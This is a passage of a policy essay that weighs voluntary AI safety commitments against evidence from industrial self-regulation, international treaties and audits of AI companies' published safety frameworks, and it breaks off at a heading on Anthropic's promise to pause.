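Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, and their reasons for joining may also affect how they would have behaved without it. If mostly clean companies join, the scheme looks effective even if it does nothing. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* notes that research in industrialised countries has found some schemes ineffective because they attracted plants that had already paid for their pollution controls.

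In a simple comparison, the bias could also make Responsible Care look worse than it was, because the programme attracted dirtier companies and these may have found it unusually hard to clean up. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, makes this objection to King and Lenox's main analysis. It also questions their analysis that allowed for permanent differences between companies, because that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

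They look for something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on the plant they are measuring. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow is then more likely to join Responsible Care, which would bring its plant in Louisiana into the programme too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana get cleaner, the programme is probably the cause.

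*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. An earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, mostly found no difference, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

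The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even so, this is the best evidence that Responsible Care did some good. The benefit may not have lasted, because Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010.

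A plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people who live nearby. If that is right, voluntary AI commitments should work better at preventing the theft of a company's model weights, which is a serious loss for the company, than at preventing a release that mainly endangers people outside it.

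### Auditors without a standard

The chemical industry later added outside checks. Li and colleagues describe two informal tests that helped show why critics wanted them. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, called 192 Responsible Care facilities and asked nine questions about policies the facilities were supposed to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information. The association had introduced reviews by other companies in 1996 and required independent certification from 2005.

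King and Lenox had suggested that a scheme like this might need "informed outsiders" who could impose sanctions. The new rules brought in outsiders but did little about sanctions. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents either, perhaps because companies already had good reasons to prevent them.

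The certifiers examined management practices, so they could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing pollution. But the original code had set no limit on pollution for them to check. Outside audits are worth much less without definite requirements, and an auditor who assesses an AI company against a safety framework that the company wrote itself would have the same difficulty.

### A government programme with no penalties

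In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a voluntary programme to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies joined, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Companies did not have to accept numerical targets of their own, and they faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. Members got publicity and certificates. The EPA reported that the country had reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early.

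GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, examined the first few years of the 33/50 programme in *Toxic Substances* (1994). About 40 per cent of the reductions since 1988 had happened before the programme started, and about 26 per cent came from companies that never joined. These two shares may overlap. Releases of many chemicals that the programme didn't target had also fallen substantially. GAO concluded that most of the reduction couldn't readily be credited to the programme.

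Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, so those frameworks likewise can't be counted as results of the Seoul commitments, which the companies made in May 2024.

Vidovic and Khanna avoided part of the selection problem by studying 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined, though only some of the factories had made commitments of their own. Emissions of the 17 chemicals fell, but a factory's commitment didn't explain the fall. Other economists have found that members reduced their emissions more. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) review this literature in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* and report a pattern that may help reconcile the findings. Companies that had already faced inspections were more likely both to join 33/50 and to cut emissions as part of it.

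Their review covers many other American programmes, whose results were mixed. Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting, saved energy, though members would have made some of the upgrades anyway. Members of Climate Wise improved for a year or two before the gains disappeared. In the Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, participants increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs. State pollution-prevention programmes did better, lowering the average facility's toxic releases by 10 to 15 per cent. Members of the Strategic Goals Program made little extra progress at first and more later. The threat of regulation partly explained the reductions by both members and non-members.

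Griffiths and colleagues then studied a programme in Ohio. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 accepted, along with nine uninvited facilities. Each member chose its own goal. All 53 reported their progress for the first year, but only 42 did for the second. The invited facilities significantly reduced their air emissions whether or not they joined. Hearing from a regulator that they were among the state's worst polluters probably influenced them more than making a promise did. Members did cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act by more than non-members did, so even here the promise seems to have worked best alongside a law.

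### Peer inspection with a regulator behind it

The most admired self-regulation scheme belongs to the American nuclear industry. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In its own part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the institute says that all 22 companies licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant are members. It also says that it sets standards above the legal minimum and inspects plants with teams that include staff from other companies. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, quotes an official description of an inspection that lasts five to six weeks, including two weeks of preparation and two at the plant.

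A bad evaluation from the institute raises a company's insurance costs. The institute keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. This makes sense for finding problems, but the public has to trust the industry's account of how well the system works.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own inspectors and legal powers. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored its peers could expect the commission to step in. King later argued more generally in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on impartial checks together with either pressure from campaigners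 or the threat of government regulation.

American nuclear plants perform well, and the median plant is available to generate more than 93 per cent of its potential output. However, emergency reactor shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and the institute says that its goal of halving serious events is proving difficult. It is hard to tell how much the institute has improved safety, because every company joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The statistical evidence that the institute works is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't.

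After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies could create a body like the nuclear institute. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission had in mind "a supplement to government oversight". Few of the institute's admirers have proposed using it without a regulator.

### Why governments choose hard or soft law

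Governments face a similar choice when they make agreements with each other. The standard account, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), sorts agreements by three features: whether the rules are legally binding, how precise they are, and whether governments delegate power to a court or another third party to interpret and apply them. Hard law has a high degree of all three, and an agreement becomes softer as any of them weakens. This definition of soft law is broader than the usual one because it includes binding treaties that have vague duties or no third party to interpret and apply them.

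On this account, governments prefer hard law when cooperation is valuable and cheating is tempting. A precise obligation with a third party to apply it makes each government's promise more credible and saves governments from renegotiating whenever a dispute comes up. But hard law takes longer to negotiate, and governments give up some freedom of action, which they particularly dislike when security is at stake. Soft law is easier to agree on, and it lets governments with different interests compromise. It also suits problems that nobody understands well yet, because governments can learn before they commit.

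*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which considers what other fields could learn from the tobacco treaty, warns that negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and that the benefits come late. One remedy is to agree a general treaty first and add detailed protocols later, as governments did with the illicit tobacco trade.

Developers and countries have a lot to gain by cheating on AI agreements, which is a strong reason for governments to choose hard law, but scientific uncertainty and military interest are strong reasons to choose soft law. Abbott and Snidal can explain why governments chose soft law at Seoul, but they don't show that it was enough. An agreement may be easy to sign because it changes very little, and a government may choose it for that reason.

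### Ozone, climate and banks

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It set dates for cutting the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got an extra ten years for most of the early cuts, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of switching to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out nearly all the chemicals on the original lists.

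Some of this might have happened without the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. But the treaty also held up after a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists could measure the chemical in the air, so they didn't have to rely on government reports.

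The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was just as binding. It gave industrialised countries numerical limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, and a country that missed its limit had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 per cent added. But a country could withdraw before this penalty applied. Canada was far above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and developing countries, including China, had no limits. The countries that stayed met their targets, some of them by buying credits, but the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had made several of the targets very easy to meet.

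The Paris Agreement of 2015 is closer to the Seoul design. Each country chooses its own climate target. It is legally required to submit a new target every five years and to report on progress, but not to reach the target. The agreement's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Almost every country joined, which Kyoto never achieved. But only about a dozen governments met the February 2025 deadline for new targets, even though submitting one was among the agreement's few requirements. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

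The Basel banking standards are the best example for those who think soft law can be enough. In 1988 a committee of central banks and supervisors from rich countries agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee has no legal authority, but more than 100 countries have written its standards into their own rules. A bank that wants to operate in New York or London needs permission from supervisors there, who are wary of banks from countries with weak rules, so governments that adopted the standard made it easier for their own banks to operate abroad.

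The Basel banking standards are voluntary for governments, but a bank in a country that has adopted them must obey a supervisor who can fine it or take away its licence. The Seoul AI commitments are voluntary for companies too. Basel therefore shows that a non-binding international standard can work when countries enforce it through binding national rules.

Its record is also mixed. Many of the banks that needed rescue in 2008 had reported more capital than the standards required, because the risk weights treated dangerous assets as safe. Competition has weakened the standards too. In January 2025 British regulators postponed most of the latest set until 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans and the effect on competitiveness. Regulators with decades of practice in cooperating were in a small race to the bottom, or at least waiting for others to move.

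Other non-binding standards have had far less effect. In 2010 members of the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that were short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* covers four high-income countries, where most interviewees said the code had led to no significant change in policy. They had given similar answers in a study eleven months after adoption, and little had changed after four years. Governments gained little by following this code, whereas countries that followed Basel gained access for their banks.

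### What 224 studies of treaties found

The largest review of treaties gives little support to the idea that making soft agreements binding is enough to fix them when they fail. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

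Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly didn't. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, conclude that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in the weaker fields more effective. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* describes enforcement as the key treaty feature that negotiators can adjust, according to the review. It also notes that successful treaties seemed to work more through changes in norms and habits than through long-term legal mechanisms.

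These findings need some caution because researchers have measured the effects of very few of the more than 250,000 treaties. Selection is also a problem, because governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Some results are hard to take at face value. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour, but it is difficult to see how, and better reporting or economic change might explain at least some of the rise.

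Still, the pattern is consistent with the individual cases. A country that breaks a trade agreement can lose access to a market, so its partners can respond without a world police force. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, gained some of the same power by restricting trade. An AI agreement could perhaps do the same by limiting the advanced chips that countries outside it can buy, because chips are physical goods and few companies can make them. Restricting models would be much harder, since anyone who has the weights can copy them across a border.

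### How far these cases resemble AI

The table below sets each scheme against the five requirements. The verdicts are judgements, and some of them are close.

| Scheme | Coverage | Definite duty | Outside checking | Consequence for breach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Most output, few of the firms | No | Only later, of management practices | Expulsion, not used in the first decade | Programme survived, but effects doubtful |
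| 33/50 | Over 60% of targeted emissions | For the country, not for each company | Public emissions data, required by law | None | Little tested in five years |
| Nuclear institute | Every licensed operator | Yes | Peers, plus a separate regulator | Insurance costs, possible regulatory action | Since 1979 |
| Montreal Protocol | Every country | Yes | National reports and air measurements | Possible loss of trade and funding | Yes |
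| Kyoto Protocol | Most rich countries | Yes | Expert review | A penalty that countries could escape by leaving | No |
| Paris Agreement | Almost every country | For procedure only | Expert review of reports | None | Weak |
| Basel standards | Most international banks | Yes | National supervisors | Through national law | Partial |

Frontier AI looks most like nuclear power in its number of firms. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by early 2025, compared with the institute's 22 members and the 1,500 companies that King and Lenox studied. In a small group, companies can watch each other more easily, and a defector is harder to ignore. But twenty companies are too few for the statistical methods that economists used on chemical plants, so nobody will be able to run a convincing version of the Dow test on AI developers. Evidence about the commitments will have to come from examining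 what each company does.

AI differs from nuclear power in how companies compete. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition between American nuclear operators, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a less careful one. AI companies sell to the same customers around the world, and the competitive pressure on them is closer to what banks faced, where it weakened the Basel standards.

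The chemical and nuclear schemes each followed a disaster that made every company in the industry look dangerous. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and government saw an industry as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a catastrophe at one could bring strict laws on them all. But customers can easily tell their products apart, and a company may hope to gain from a rival's trouble.

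Harm from AI is also harder to see in advance. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates. By contrast, scientists can detect a banned gas from another continent, and American law required factories to report emissions even if they hadn't joined a voluntary scheme. Those reports allowed researchers to discover that Responsible Care and 33/50 had achieved less than they seemed to. Without a similar duty to report, a weak AI scheme could look successful for years.

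The pace of change is the strongest reason to keep some flexibility. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, while a nuclear reactor runs for decades. Basel's revisions have taken many years from agreement to national law, which would be far too slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide. If its members can't reach consensus, they can vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds all of them without another round of ratification. They have used this power several times as the science improved. Governments could give a technical body similar power to adjust thresholds for AI models as the evidence changes, while keeping the duty to stay below them fixed.

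## What audits of company compliance found

AI models have no equivalent of the factories' public emissions reports, so auditors of AI companies' promises have to start from what the companies publish about themselves. The most thorough audit covers promises made before the Seoul ones. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

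### Scoring the White House commitments

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer. The text sets no standard for how much of any of this is enough.

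Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored 16 companies on all 30, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero if they didn't or if the researchers found no documents.

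One indicator asks whether a company limits access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Microsoft and OpenAI got the point because both describe a secure research environment with access controls. Amazon got zero because the researchers found no statement that it restricts access in this way. Anthropic also got zero because its safety framework discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically say that these tools restrict access to the weights. Anthropic is unlikely to let all its staff copy its most valuable asset, so the zero means only that the researchers couldn't confirm the restriction from its public documents.

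The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83 per cent, and Apple came last with four, or 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied a good deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
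| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got all four points automatically. Removing those 32 points lowers the share of indicators satisfied across all companies only from 53 to 50 per cent.

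Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper's average of 23 per cent for this commitment counts Palantir as fully compliant, although its text lists Palantir among the eleven. Scores were low partly because some of the signatories hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. Companies also have a decent reason to say little about their security. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have said more.

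The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. These findings overlap heavily, since six of the first seven signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the audit has the same selection problem as the studies of Responsible Care.

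### What the scorers disagreed about

Two researchers first scored every indicator independently, and they disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but random answers to yes-or-no questions would match about half the time. The team had also made the indicators more concrete than the commitments before scoring began. Promises on which careful readers differ about a quarter of the time are hardly definite duties, and the researchers name the vague wording as a main cause of the disagreement.

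The companies also interpreted the wording differently. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce counted a program that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also recommend that commitments fit the company's business, since a promise to guard model weights means little for a firm that trains no models. Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify commitments. For instance, each company could report, six months after signing, what it did for each promise and whether it did anything it wouldn't have done otherwise. Anthropic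 already keeps a web page that matches its promises to its actions, though the page is Anthropic's own assessment.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to audit, because it had a deadline and anyone can check whether the document exists. METR's December 2025 list includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

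On the latest evidence, the count still seems to be 12 out of 20, more than a year after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which includes notes on events up to February 2026, lists the same six companies as having no published framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and reports that neither had published one.

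None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, is among the 12. Chinese developers have made commitments at home instead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul text. The companies promised to assess the safety of models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 update extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that developers could adopt as their own, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

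Chinese law also requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mostly concern content and security rather than catastrophe. A Chinese company without a framework may therefore be under closer supervision on other matters than an American company with one, but it has still not done what it promised in Seoul.

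Some of the other companies without a published framework may have good reasons. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies send a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have given regulators a document that the public hasn't seen. Inflection may no longer have any models close enough to the frontier for the commitments to cover.

### The case for counting this as a success

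Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly point out that the frameworks appeared quickly. METR's list from March 2025, ten months after the summit, already included all 12, though xAI's was only a draft. The 12 companies include the leading American developers, and no law required them to publish. Legislatures seldom get so many companies in several countries to act within ten months. The frameworks also gave lawmakers something to build on, as Garfinkel had hoped in Seoul. The European code and a Californian law that took effect in January 2026 both now call for large developers to have one.

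This is a good argument for promises as a first step, but a weaker one for using them to replace law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks predate Seoul, so the summit can have prompted at most ten of the 12. The two METR lists also differ only in updates to existing frameworks, which suggests that the companies willing to publish did so early and that nothing has since persuaded the rest. Five developers have published fuller frameworks more recently, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and America.

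### What the frameworks contain

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework with a very thin document, but the signatories also promised to include thresholds and halting conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has none. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories have published a framework with the main parts of what they promised.

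Stelling and colleagues graded the same 12 frameworks in much more detail for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

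Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51, so a large part of the gap isn't due to immature science. On governance, which includes who decides and who audits, copying the best provisions would earn 75 per cent, while the median was 20. Only Anthropic described anything like an executive in charge of risk. All 12 companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.

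Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and a company could keep every Seoul promise and still score badly on it. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent. They also graded a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. Their most useful finding for this question is probably that frameworks tend to use phrases like "as appropriate" for the largest decisions, such as whether to pause, and often don't say who has the final word. An outsider therefore can't predict what the company will do at a threshold, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

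### Grading the companies

The AI Safety Index assesses companies' practices as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes it. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, in six areas that range from risk assessment to whistleblowing. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas the experts knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

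Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. The table sets these results beside the two earlier audits.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Seoul framework, SaferAI score | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
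| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D− (0.88) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F (0.33) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F (0.47) |

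Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three columns, which is some evidence that the audits measure a real difference between companies. The order of the other companies depends on what each audit measures. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it explains more explicitly how a model could cause a disaster, but Google DeepMind is well ahead on the index, which also covers areas such as research and testing.

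In the lower half of the table, scores have little apparent relation to whether a company signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, which never signed, scores almost the same as Z.ai, which did, and DeepSeek, another non-signatory, scores higher than Mistral, a signatory. Four companies is a tiny sample, and Chinese law may explain part of the pattern. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) observed that mandatory content labels and incident reports gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators.

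Four companies' grades fell between December 2025 and July 2026, and only Meta's rose. In the meantime, the institute had added one expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so changes in method may explain part of the difference. But the experts also marked companies down for retreating from earlier promises to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting alternative.

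Some of the index's indicators are odd. One records whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice, and another gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. A reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated would grade some of these indicators differently. The facts in the evidence sheets, such as what each company has published, are more dependable than the letter grades.

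### Do companies follow their frameworks?

There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were in operation. The institute's index lists Meta's framework the same way, and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still in progress. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed any of this. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and its experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Some companies pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using a model widely before outside testing of it had finished.

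Outsiders can sometimes catch a breach when a company has promised to publish something. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document on its tests, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. If a company breaks a promise about its internal practices, such as keeping certain staff away from the model weights, there is no missing document for outsiders to notice.

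### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 countries have tried to get companies to report in a standard form. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, they agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI with 11 commitments on matters such as risk management and transparency. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas of their work, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

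The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* covers the first 19 reports, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives the first round's eventual total as 25. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed, but so did telecoms companies, advisory firms and universities, so the total is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers. The Future of Life Institute found no reports from Meta, xAI or Mistral, all of which are based in G7 countries. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai hadn't filed either, though China isn't in the G7.

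The OECD (2025) read the reports favourably, writing in its press release that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations had increasingly sophisticated ways of testing for risk. This may be true, but it rests on the companies' own descriptions, which the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact", according to a disclaimer on the reporting site. In this respect the scheme resembles the self-assessments of Responsible Care's early years. It improves on that programme in one way, since anyone can read the answers and hold a company to them later.

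In May, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the scheme to broaden participation, particularly among small and medium-sized businesses (OECD, 2026). More reports from small firms would do little to make up for the absence of Meta and xAI.

### Compliance, cause and risk

All these audits measure disclosure and treat it as a sign of conduct. A careful company that publishes little can therefore get a low score, as Anthropic did on access to its weights, and a careless company with a good policy writer can get a high one. Apart from the promise of public reporting, the White House commitments didn't require companies to publish their evidence, so a zero in that audit doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Spending more time searching company websites wouldn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but an inspector with the right to enter their offices and read internal records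 could.

It is also hard to know what companies would have done without the pledges. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do this anyway. Nobody can compare signatories with non-signatories, as economists did for Responsible Care, because nearly every leading Western developer signed the AI commitments. There are also no comparable scores from before 2023. Several companies published their Seoul frameworks close to the deadline, which suggests that the promise had some effect on publication. There is no similar evidence for an effect on testing or security.

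Even a point a company has earned may have little to do with danger. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues note this and explain that they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Stelling and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a framework can score well for having a threshold even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The certifiers of Responsible Care had the same problem with factories' procedures for reducing pollution.

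## What companies did when a promise became costly

Audits mostly record what companies do while a promise is easy to keep. Durability, the last of the five requirements, depends on what they do later, when a rival has released a better model or a safeguard turns out to be expensive. Leading AI companies have faced this kind of pressure several times since the Seoul summit. Some rewrote their promises or kept them late, and a few made sacrifices they had never promised to make.

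### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In Seoul, OpenAI promised to continue with a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be below its own threshold. Eleven months later, it published the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

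OpenAI attached four conditions to making an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The Decoder noted that the clause appeared just after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Fortune (2025) listed the clause among the criticisms of the new framework, along with OpenAI's decision to make its tests for political disinformation optional. The critics it quoted included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

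The clause is defensible, because OpenAI's restraint protects hardly anyone if customers can get the same dangerous help from a careless rival. The promise to disclose any adjustment is also useful, because outsiders would at least know about it. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous model is on the market, a second adds less to the total risk, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards a long way and still meet the condition. One careless company could therefore give all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards.

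### Anthropic's promise to pause

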